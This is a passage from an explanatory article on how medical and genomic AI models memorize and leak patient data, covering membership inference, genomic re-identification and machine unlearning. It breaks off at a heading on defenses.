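Doctors often write a follow-up note by editing the previous one, a practice called copy-forward. This repeats a single event across many training examples. Suppose Anna Berg had tuberculosis in 2019 and a line about it appears in ten of her visit notes. Three passes over the data would train the model on that line 30 times.

Patients in the family-practice data had 14 notes on average. Among the memorized passages that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues conclude that copy-forward probably increases the memorization of sensitive facts, but they did not train a second model on the same records without the repeats, which would be needed to prove it.

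Doctors usually change a few words when they copy a passage into a new note, but the edited copies can still contribute to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) report in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy, so ten lightly edited versions of a line could have about the same effect as eight identical ones.

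A sentence that recurs in one patient's file may be the most identifying text in it. A hospital that removes only the most frequent passages in its data would remove sentences shared by thousands of patients, which identify none of them. Its memorization score would fall, but the sentences repeated within a single patient's file would remain.

### Hospital records with a longer prompt

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who already holds part of a patient record could extract more of it from a model (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*). They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. They then gave each model the start of a training record and checked whether its output contained 30 tokens in a row that matched the rest.

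Longer prompts produced far more matches. For the general-purpose version, the match rate rose from 2.3% with a 50-token prompt to 28.2% with a 500-token prompt. Before fine-tuning, the same model's rate rose from zero to 7.2%, even though it had not trained on these records, so some matches must come from standard wording or text repeated from the prompt.

In 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 items that count as protected health information under US rules. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names (including doctors' names) and 79 were locations. The researchers checked every item against the original record, which confirms that the items were correct but doesn't show how many the model could have guessed. The count also covers only the fine-tuned model. A manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped with their records found another 98 sensitive details that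 the standard definition doesn't cover, including 19 mentions of substance abuse or similar histories.

Stopping early would have helped less here than in the family-practice study. Li and colleagues measured one of the models after every training pass. Memorization had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The most accurate version had a 7.5% match rate, compared with 11.6% after ten passes.

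They also tested whether fine-tuning removes what a model memorized earlier by comparing Meditron-7B, a medical language model, before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Both versions reproduced 62% to 87% of the clinical guideline passages that either one reproduced, depending on prompt length. The test used guidelines rather than patient notes, but the result gives little reason to expect that further training would have removed the notes from the Stanford and MIT model.

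### Coded records

Many medical models train on sequences of standard codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests, rather than on doctors' notes, and predict which codes come next. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on one such model, EHRMamba2, which they trained on a public set of de-identified hospital records.

Prompts with demographics alone gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.62 for infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health. With the first 50 codes of a patient's record, these rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. Appointment details produced about the same average in the family-practice study, but this result is much weaker evidence of memorization, because a good model should draw conclusions from the extensive medical information in 50 codes, and an appointment date contains none. For example, when one patient's prompt included a very low count of a type of immune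 cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its attempts, but a doctor might also suspect HIV from that count.

Other predictions were harder to explain. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged from an emergency department, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts. To separate memory from inference, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age in flagged prompts. If a small change makes a prediction much less likely, the prediction may depend on one person's record. In the two cases they discuss in detail, the prediction stayed similar for patients of similar age, which suggests a general pattern. This test is less direct than a comparison with similar patients outside the training data, because the model could still produce a memorized fact after the age is changed.

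They also tried membership inference, using up to 1,024 tokens of each record. Scores differed slightly between patients inside and outside the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether rare patients are most at risk

Evidence from medical images suggests that rarity alone does not identify the records that need protection. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included a given canary image. The difference between the two models' losses on that image measures memorization directly.

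Every combination of model type and dataset tested showed memorization, but the rarest class of images was not the most memorized. How distinctive an image looked also mattered. On a dataset with equal numbers of images in each class, a controlled change to the gray tones raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480. The same change moved the scores of two similarly rare classes in opposite directions, so no simple visual rule predicts memorization either. These scores show that the weights changed in response to an image, but they don't show that anyone could recover the image.

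This complicates the theoretical argument that models must memorize rare cases to be accurate, but doesn't refute it. The members of a rare class can look alike, and a common class can contain one very odd scan, which hospitals would miss if they gave extra protection only to patients with rare diseases.

### When membership reveals the diagnosis

An attacker may be able to learn a patient's diagnosis without recovering any text or image. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied membership inference against diagnostic models, which take in a scan or a set of measurements and return the probability of a disease. Their example is a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who can establish that a patient's blood test was in that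 data learns the diagnosis, even though the test alone may not show it. Membership in a general collection of chest X-rays would reveal much less.

The attack resembles the loss-based test for language models, but uses the model's confidence in its prediction. The attacker submits the target's record to the model and compares its confidence with that of similar models trained with or without that record. The attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the record and at least one comparison model.

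Earlier audits averaged the attack's success over all records. Knolle and colleagues, most of them in Munich, instead trained 200 models for each of seven medical datasets, each on a random selection of patients, and worked out the success for every record separately. If $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the (rescaled) confidence when a record was in training, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the same when it was not, then

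$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are equal, a gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a gap of three gives 0.98. Each patient's score is that of their most exposed record, because recognizing one record is enough.

In every dataset a few patients were highly vulnerable, some with scores close to 1, even though attacks did little better than chance on average. An average can hide such patients, because if one in a thousand scores 0.99 and the rest score 0.50, the mean is still 0.50. This also makes overall results less reassuring, such as the small difference between members and non-members that *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found in a clinical question-answering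 model.

Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, while about one in ten did with the largest. The largest model also made better diagnoses, so a developer would have good reason to choose it.

Small groups tended to be overrepresented among the most vulnerable records, though group size was only weakly to moderately related to risk. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, appeared among the riskiest 1% of records more than twice as often as expected from their share of the data. In a set of mammograms, scans with suspicious findings appeared among the riskiest 1% almost 13 times as often as expected. The models were trained only to judge breast density and never received the tumor findings, which fits the image audit's result that an image's appearance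 affects memorization.

Hellmich (2026), in the Munich university's account of the work, quotes Knolle's hypothetical case of a recovered cancer patient who gave her data to research. In the example, an insurer learns years later that a tumor model was trained on her data and charges her more, and she may never find out why.

### How much the attacker already has to know

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT professor and co-author of the family-practice and coded-records studies, argues that many attacks of this kind matter little in practice. In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, she describes an attacker who must know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to extract any information from the model. With access to that much protected data already, she asks, "why would I need to attack a large foundation model for more?"

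This is a sound objection to experiments that start from 50 medical codes or a 500-token excerpt. An attacker with that excerpt has probably already read the most damaging information in the record. But the appointment details in the later study contain no laboratory values or other medical facts. A relative who saw a confirmation email but couldn't open the patient's chart could still have had a good chance of learning about an abortion if they had access to that model.

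The immunotherapy example is a problem for her argument even though the attacker already has a set of laboratory values, perhaps from a stolen file, because membership inference adds a diagnosis that the values don't contain. Some patients in the Munich study remained vulnerable when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

Her point is strongest when few people can query the model. If only the doctors treating a patient can use it, they gain nothing from the attack because they can read the same facts in the chart. But if the hospital publishes the weights, anyone who has seen one of the patient's appointment reminders can try the attack, and the patient can't change a date of birth or the date of a past visit to stop them.

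Memorization can also harm patients without any attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) builds on the Munich work and reports that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, even when their health has changed. If Anna Berg recovers from tuberculosis and comes back with a sore knee, a model trained on her old file could still overestimate the chance that she has tuberculosis.

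## What genomic models retain, and why relatives are exposed too

A genomic language model treats DNA as text in four letters, A, C, G and T, which stand for its nucleotides. Some models learn to predict the next letter, and others learn to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use these models to estimate whether a mutation is harmful and to design new sequences.

The large public models were trained on little private data. Evo 2 learned from more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides from public collections that span all domains of life (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*). Even the standard human reference genome is a composite of several anonymous donors. The risk to patients starts when a hospital or biobank fine-tunes such a model on DNA from its own patients or volunteers.

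### How few variants identify a person

People share more than 99% of their DNA. Most of the differences are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where some people have one letter and some have another. Suppose half of all chromosomes have an A at a certain position and half have a G. Everyone has two copies of the chromosome, so a quarter of people are AA, half are AG and a quarter are GG. Two strangers have the same combination with probability

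$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{8}$$

For 30 such positions that vary independently, the chance of a complete match is $(3/8)^{30}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-13}$. With eight billion people alive, the pattern is almost certainly unique.

Real variants are less evenly split, and neighboring ones tend to occur together, so identifying someone can take more of them. *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin, 2026) cites studies that put the number at 30 to 80 SNPs. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a few hundred for someone who checks them against consumer genealogy databases.

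A unique genetic pattern has no name attached, but genealogy databases can help link it to a person. In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues showed that a database covering about 2% of a population can identify nearly anyone in that population through a third cousin or closer relative. Anna Berg could be identified this way without ever taking a DNA test.

### Planted DNA in four models

Nobody has yet shown how much of a patient's genome an attacker could extract from a model fine-tuned on a human cohort. The closest experiment is a canary test by Nemecek and colleagues. They added 100 random canaries, each 64 nucleotides long, to a training set of 1,000 sequences of 256 nucleotides. Equal numbers of canaries appeared 1, 5, 10 and 20 times. They ran the test on four datasets: computer-generated random DNA, the reference genomes of the bacterium *E. coli* and of yeast, and a public benchmark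 of promoters, the sequences where a cell starts reading a gene.

They fine-tuned four models on each dataset. Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, has seven billion parameters, and the other three have between 13 million and 117 million. They fine-tuned Evo with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Some developers might expect this to limit memorization because it changes so little of the model.

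It did not seem to help. Evo recovered every canary in the three datasets of real DNA, including those that appeared only once. On the random DNA it recovered an average of 63% to 69%, which includes one training run that recovered only about 5%. SimpleDNALM, a small model built for the study, recovered about 10% of the canaries inserted once and 88% to 100% of those inserted 20 times. DNABERT-2 recovered about 12–15% however often a canary appeared, perhaps because it learned to fill gaps, like the BERT model in the early hospital experiment.

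Evo could see even the canaries inserted only once up to 25 times, because training could make up to 25 passes over the data. The canaries also made up a large part of the data. With 25 at each level of repetition, there were $25 \times (1 + 5 + 10 + 20) = 900$ copies alongside 1,000 ordinary sequences. A biobank's data would contain far more DNA, so any one sequence would be a much smaller share of it.

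### What counted as recovery

Nemecek and colleagues gave each model the start of a canary and used beam search, which extends the ten most promising continuations in parallel, to produce up to 1,000 candidates. They then ranked the true canary among the candidates by the probability the model gave it. Their measure of memorization is exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019:

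$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of strings that the canary $s$ could have been, and $\text{rank}(s)$ is its position when those strings are ordered from most to least probable. There are $4^{64} = 2^{128}$ strings of 64 nucleotides, so a canary ranked first has the maximum exposure of 128 bits, and one ranked last has an exposure of zero.

Ranking first among 1,000 candidates corresponds to about 10 bits of exposure, so a list of that length can't establish an exposure of 128 bits. Beam search also doesn't guarantee that the list contains the most probable strings, and the part of the canary supplied as a prefix isn't secret. Nemecek and colleagues don't state how long the prefix was or what rank or degree of similarity counted as a recovery, so we can't tell from the 100% figure how often an attacker who lacked the canary would have obtained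 it.

The paper's perplexity figures give further reason for caution. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely options for each token. For a model that predicts single nucleotides, uniform guessing gives a perplexity of 4. SimpleDNALM's average perplexity on the canaries was between 3.83 and 3.93, so its predictions were barely better than guessing.

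That average covers all the canaries, and the model probably predicted the most repeated ones better. But even if the other three quarters had a perplexity of 4, an overall average of 3.83 would put the most repeated quarter at about 3.3. The model would then give the correct nucleotide a probability of roughly 30%, compared with 25% for a guess. Beam search could still find a canary if the correct nucleotide held that slight lead at almost every position, but it is surprising that this would happen for nearly all of the most repeated canaries.

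In a follow-up experiment on random DNA, SimpleDNALM's recovery rate rose from 36% for canaries of 32 nucleotides to 62% for canaries of 128, while its perplexity rose from 3.92 to 3.96. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that the recovery rate rose because longer canaries supplied longer prefixes. But a longer random string should be harder to reproduce in full, so the test may have counted a partial match or a high rank on the list as a recovery.

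Their check of whether someone could spot the canaries in the training data also appears to contain an error. Length alone should perfectly separate sequences of 64 nucleotides from sequences of 256, but they report an AUROC of 0.506 for length, close to chance.

Evo's perplexity is better evidence of memorization than its recovery rate. On the three real datasets, it was about 2.55 for the canaries and 3.85 for DNA outside the training data. The canaries were random, so knowledge of biology could not have helped the model predict them. A perplexity of 2.55 leaves about 86 bits of uncertainty over 64 nucleotides, down from 128, so the weights held a good deal of information about the canaries. But an attacker who had the first half of a typical canary would still have a chance of only about one in ten trillion of generating the second half in one sample, which is far too low for extraction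 by sampling.

### Natural sequences and their relatives

Mao and colleagues extracted training data from the released seven-billion-parameter Evo 2 model without fine-tuning it. They gave the model prefixes of 300 or 500 nucleotides from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria), and generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 nucleotides for each prefix. If at least eight continuations were nearly identical, they treated them as possibly memorized. An attacker can do this without seeing the model's probabilities or training data.

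About 2.7 million continuations produced 888 such groups. Of these, 85 matched at least 500 nucleotides of a training sequence with 99% identity. After the researchers removed repetitive DNA and sequences that matched more than one record, 22 remained.

Many of those 22 matches could have come from related records. Related phages and plasmids share long stretches of DNA, so a model can reproduce part of one record after learning it from another. Mao and colleagues therefore searched for each recovered sequence in the collection that had supplied their prefixes. Eleven of the 22 had a counterpart there with at least 99% identity, and 18 had one with at least 98%. The remaining four came from only two regions of DNA.

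Extraction from a natural genome is therefore possible but seems rare. The same ambiguity would arise with people. If a model trained on Anna Berg and her sister outputs a stretch of DNA that both carry, no one can tell from the output alone whose record it came from.

### Leaks from embeddings and mutation profiles

Some institutions may prefer to share embeddings instead of DNA sequences. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input, and a partner can use embeddings to train a disease classifier without seeing the sequences. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer tested whether an attacker who intercepts the embeddings can reconstruct the DNA sequences from them in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026).

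Researchers cut the human reference genome into millions of short windows, computed an embedding for each, and trained a second model to turn embeddings back into DNA. For 25-nucleotide windows it had not seen in training, the second model recovered the exact sequence from 96% of the Evo 2 embeddings. It was less accurate on longer windows. At 100 nucleotides, its reconstructions were about 67% similar to the originals, compared with 34% to 44% for random guesses.

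They then tried to identify one person among 1,000 participants in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of human DNA. They compared the target's reconstructed windows with every participant's genome and chose the closest overall match. When the windows were chosen to contain a common SNP and their locations were known, Evo 2 embeddings of 32 windows, covering 800 of the genome's roughly three billion positions, were enough to identify the right person 99% of the time. DNABERT-2 embeddings required 256 windows. With randomly chosen windows, Evo 2 needed 512 and DNABERT-2 needed 4,096.

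The attacker must already have the target's genome in the comparison panel, so the attack reveals mainly what accompanies the embeddings, such as a diagnosis. The reconstructions can also contain a person's own variants. Kreuer and colleagues used Evo 2 embeddings to reconstruct 326 of 338 windows without error. All 338 differed from the reference genome and were absent from the second model's training data. This leak doesn't depend on memorization, because the person's DNA enters the model as an input. Deleting that person's data from the model's training set would not protect embeddings that a hospital has already sent out.

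Belfiore and colleagues studied models that generate artificial mutation profiles, which researchers could share in place of real ones. They wrote out the chromosome 22 variants of 2,504 people as text, fine-tuned GPT-2 on that text, and trained a model about a tenth the size of GPT-2 from scratch. Their membership inference attack combines the usual signals, such as loss, with biological features of the output. The attacker gives the model a mutation from the target's profile, lets it generate the rest, and measures features such as the share of insertions and deletions. A classifier then predicts whether the target was in the training data.

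On average, the combined attack worked better than one based on the model's signals alone, though results varied considerably between runs. About 95% of the mutations that GPT-2 generated had appeared in its training data. This doesn't mean that it reproduced individual profiles, because many people share the same common mutations and GPT-2 gave nearly the same set to every artificial person.

### How to read a gene that someone has removed

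James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, asked the researchers who published his genome to leave out one gene, *APOE*. Its ε4 version raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Dale Nyholt and colleagues soon pointed out that the DNA on either side of the gap could still reveal which versions he had. The curators then removed about two million nucleotides around the gene.

The inference works because parents pass on chromosomes in long pieces. Variants that lie close together tend to stay together for many generations, a pattern geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. To fill a gap by a method called imputation, a researcher looks in a panel of complete genomes for chromosomes with the same variants around the gap. If 97 out of 100 such chromosomes have a C at the missing position, C is a good guess.

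Two SNPs determine a person's *APOE* type. Researchers routinely impute them, because a chip that reads about 500,000 other SNPs costs less than $100, as Vuoksimaa, Palviainen and colleagues (2020) note in *Accuracy of Imputation for Apolipoprotein E ε Alleles in Genome-Wide Genotyping Data*. The brain-imaging study *Apolipoprotein E Homozygous ε4 Allele Status* reports an accuracy score ($R^2$) above 0.99 for both.

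Imputation looks less accurate when compared with direct measurements. In *Association of Uncommon, Noncoding Variants in the APOE Region*, the imputed result disagreed with the measured one in 2.3% of cases for ε4 and 1.3% for the rarer ε2. The $R^2$ values were only 0.88 and 0.77. When few people carry a version, a method can be right about almost everyone and still miss many carriers. An imputed result is accurate enough for an insurer to act on, but it may be wrong about a particular person.

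A model trained on thousands of genomes can learn the same correlations. If someone gives it the DNA around Watson's *APOE* gene, it may be able to infer the missing sequence even if it wasn't trained on his genome.

### What remains after one record is deleted

Relatives make a missing variant even easier to infer. Suppose Anna Berg has two copies of ε4. She must have inherited one from each parent, and she passes one to every child, so her parents and children all carry it. A full brother has at least a 75% chance of carrying it.

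The inference also runs from relatives back to her. Each child inherits half of her DNA, in a different selection, so $n$ children together carry on average

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

of it. For two children that is 75%, and for three it is 87.5%. If Anna withdraws from a biobank but her three children stay, most of her DNA stays with them. Relatives' records also weaken mathematical privacy guarantees that treat each record as independent.

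If the biobank retrains its model without her record, the new model won't contain anything that could be learned only from her, including variants that nobody else in the data carries and the combination of variants that identifies her. An attacker also can't use the new model to show that she took part.

Retraining without Anna's record doesn't remove the general correlations that make imputation possible, because the model also learns them from the other participants' records. It also doesn't remove the stretches of DNA that the model memorized from her children. A rare disease variant that runs in the family could stay in the weights because a cousin's record contains it, and anyone who worked out the family connection would have reason to suspect that Anna carries it.

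Removing the family's variant would also mean deleting the relatives' records. Stanford Law School raises the case of one sibling who consents to the use of their data and another who asks for deletion. Whose wishes should prevail is a legal question, but if one sibling's records stay in the training data, about half of the other's DNA stays there too.

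## Retraining without the record, and what can still leak

The most direct way to remove a record from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch.

The forget set contains the records to be removed, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. A procedure counts as exact unlearning if it produces the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining on the retain set automatically meets this definition, but other procedures can too.

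"The same result" is harder to define because training is partly random. The program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the records into random batches, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) therefore compare distributions. The unlearning procedure must produce each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without the record would. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that giving the same answers to a fixed list of test prompts is not enough. A patient also can't confirm the deletion by looking at the weights, because the same weights could have come from training with or without her record, so the evidence has to come from how the developer produced them.

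Exact unlearning covers only the records listed for deletion. If Anna Berg's tuberculosis appears in ten visit notes and the hospital deletes nine, retraining on the remaining data exactly unlearns those nine, but the new model may still memorize the tenth. Exact unlearning also doesn't guarantee that the model will get the deleted records wrong, because, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out, a properly unlearned model should still predict any that a retrained model can infer from other data.

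### A definition that allows a small difference

Certified unlearning relaxes the exact definition by a stated amount, which leaves room for cheaper procedures. In the version that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2020, an unlearning algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in T] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T] + \delta$$

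$D$ is the full training set, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. $A$ is the training algorithm, so $A(D)$ is the original model and $A(D_r)$ is a model retrained without the forget set. $U$ is the unlearning algorithm, which takes the original model, the training data and the forget set, and returns an altered model. $T$ is any set of possible models, and both inequalities must hold for every $T$ and every $D_f$. $\Pr$ is the probability over the random choices made in training and unlearning. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is zero or more, limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta), between 0 and 1, is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that when both are zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

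Suppose $T$ is the set of models that complete "Anna Berg was diagnosed with" with "tuberculosis", and 2% of retrained models would do so. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, at most 3.3% of unlearned models can do so, because $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the bound would be above 100%, so it would not restrict how many unlearned models do so.

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that the same inequalities define differential privacy when they hold for every pair of neighboring datasets. Differential privacy therefore limits everyone's influence on the model in advance, while certified unlearning compares the model after a deletion with one retrained without the deleted data. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a substitute for deletion because each record keeps a small influence, and reducing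 that influence to zero for every record would prevent the model from learning.

Developers usually pay for a certificate in noise. The simplest method shrinks the original weights until their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most $C_0$, then adds random noise to each weight. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give the variance of that noise as

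$$\frac{8\,C_0^2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about $19\,C_0$, or 19 times the maximum length of the whole weight vector, which would destroy the model. Koloskova and colleagues instead add noise in many steps while fine-tuning the model on the retain set. Their method doesn't need the assumptions about the loss that most earlier certified methods relied on and that neural networks don't satisfy.

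The certificate makes a large practical difference. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained models on a random half of some candidate batches and had each algorithm unlearn that half. They then tried to tell from the finished model which batches had been used to train it. Their success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The bound was very small for certified methods. For uncertified ones it often exceeded 50, which would allow one probability to be $5 \times 10^{21}$ times the other.

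### Splitting the data so that retraining costs less

The cost of full retraining depends on which stage of training included the record. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls complete retraining of a large language model generally infeasible because of the scale of the data. If patients' records entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained weights and repeat just that stage. Even this becomes expensive if deletion requests keep arriving.

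Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for deletions before training starts. Their method is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the records into shards, with each record in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange information during training, so each record can affect only one model. To make a prediction, the developer runs all the models and takes a majority vote.

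The developer also divides each shard's records into slices. Training begins on the first slice, then continues on the first two together, then on the first three, and so on. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. When a patient asks for deletion, the developer takes the shard that contains her record, goes back to the checkpoint saved just before her slice was added, and repeats the later training without her record. The other shards' models stay as they are.

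Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records in 20 shards of 5,000. Without slices, deleting one record means retraining on 4,999 records instead of 99,999, or 95% fewer. Slices reduce the computation further, but by less. With five slices per shard and the same number of passes at each stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of computation, or 15 in total. If Anna Berg's record is in the fourth slice, the hospital repeats the last two stages, which take 9 units. If it is in the first, the hospital repeats all five stages, which take 15. The average over the five slices is 11 units, or 73% of the computation needed to train the shard. More slices lower this average, but never below two-thirds.

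The saving shrinks quickly when several people ask at once, because their records are usually in different shards. A shard escapes retraining only if every request misses it. With $S$ shards and $K$ requests spread at random, the chance of that is $(1 - 1/S)^K$. For $N$ records in total, the expected number to train on again is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

For the hospital's 20 shards, this gives:

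| Requests in one batch | Records to train on again | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,999 | 5% |
| 10 | 40,116 | 40% |
| 20 | 64,131 | 64% |
| 60 | 95,333 | 95% |

Sixty requests cover only 0.06% of the records but eliminate almost all of the saving in retraining. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, the saving likewise disappeared once requests exceeded about three times the number of shards. They argue that the method is still useful because deletion requests in practice have been closer to one per million records.

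The hospital could instead handle each request as it arrives. Each would take about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, so 60 requests would take as much as three full retrainings. Handling requests in a batch takes less computation, but the patients' records stay in the model until the batch is processed.

How the hospital assigns records to shards matters as much as how many shards it has. Patients in the family-practice data had an average of 14 notes each. If the hospital scattered 14 notes at random over 20 shards, that patient's deletion request would affect about half of the shards. Keeping all of a patient's notes in one shard avoids this. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping people who are likely to request deletion into small shards, but they warn that this could make the model's predictions less fair. In a hospital, those people might be the patients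 with the most stigmatized diagnoses.

### What sharding costs in accuracy

A model trained on a twentieth of the data is usually less accurate than one trained on all of it, and combining the models' votes recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced retraining time by a factor of 4.63 for eight deletion requests on shopping records and 2.45 for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

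The results were much worse on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. The loss was larger when each shard had fewer examples per category. This would be a serious problem for rare diseases, because if 40 patients in the whole hospital have a condition, each of 20 models would train on about two of them.

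Starting from a model trained on public data greatly reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted a model trained on ImageNet to a smaller set of images using ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Retraining a shard doesn't remove what the model learned from the public data, however, so this approach is acceptable only if that data contains no patients.

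According to Qiu and colleagues, most versions of SISA for language models shard the data only for the later training of an existing model. Some train and store only a small added component, an idea that leads toward models with separable modules. These methods don't help with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, because the checkpoints that SISA needs don't exist.

### Comparing the model before and after deletion

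Even if the hospital retrains the model perfectly without the deleted records, someone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one. If the developer changed nothing else, the main difference between them is what the old model learned from those records.

Researchers have used such differences to infer or reconstruct deleted data since 2021. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, applied the idea to language models, in work they presented at the NeurIPS conference as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They treat the old model's predictions as a blend of the new model's predictions and those of an imaginary model that knows only the deleted text. If $p$ is the probability that the old model gives to a token, $p'$ is the new model's probability and $q$ is the imaginary model's, the blend is

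$$\log p = (1 - \lambda)\log p' + \lambda \log q$$

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is larger if the old model trained longer on the deleted text. Solving for $q$ and writing $w$ for $1/\lambda$ gives the attack:

$$\log q = \log p' + w(\log p - \log p')$$

The attacker starts from the new model's prediction and moves it toward, and then past, the old model's. For $w = 2$, the formula divides $p^2$ by $p'$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

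Suppose the attacker gives both models the start of a deleted record and looks at three possible diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Old model, $p$ | New model, $p'$ | $p^2 / p'$ | Attacker's estimate, $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Flu | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 17% |
| Asthma | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 28% |

An attacker who saw only one of the models would guess asthma, and both models rank HIV last. But the deletion cut the probability of HIV to a quarter of its former value while the other two rose slightly, so an attacker who compares both models would guess HIV.

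Dividing by a very small probability can produce nonsense. If the old model gave some irrelevant word a chance of one in a million and the new one gave it one in a trillion, that word would score 1.0 and outscore HIV. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only tokens to which the old model gave a reasonably high probability. In most of their tests, this meant at least 1/100,000 of the probability of the old model's top choice. In the example, that threshold is 0.000005, which excludes the irrelevant word. The attacker picks the token with the highest $q$, adds it to the prompt and repeats the calculation for the next token.

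### How much the comparison reveals

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated medical model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 patient records, each with a name, a date of birth, a visit date and a doctor's note. They fine-tuned a model on all of them for 11 passes, then went back to the pretrained weights and fine-tuned again without 100 randomly chosen records. Of the 100 deleted continuations, the new model alone reproduced none exactly, the old model alone reproduced 14%, and the two together reproduced 21%.

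The attacker could have extracted two-thirds of that leak from the old model alone, without waiting for the deletion. The deletion added only seven records, but the comparison also beat the old model alone in all six tests on other data, which paired two language models with three collections of text. On news articles, for example, the comparison raised exact recovery from 10.1% to 22.4% with the small model Phi-1.5, but only from 38.4% to 43.8% with Llama 2 7B, which had memorized far more of the articles.

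This fits another of their results, that the comparison helped less when they trained the old model for more passes, because that model could already reproduce more of the text on its own. The comparison adds most when the old model has memorized a record too weakly to reproduce it on its own. Such records may be common in a well-run project that stops training early.

The number of deleted records made little difference, so a hospital can't count on hiding one patient's deletion by batching it with many others.

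The medical test favored the attacker in some ways. Eleven passes are a lot, and the records were synthetic. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker who knows a patient's name, birth date or visit date, but their default prefix was the first half of a text, which in a medical note may already contain the complaint. In the records they print, the prefix and recovered text together include a visit to discuss HIV prevention.

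### Defenses and what they cost

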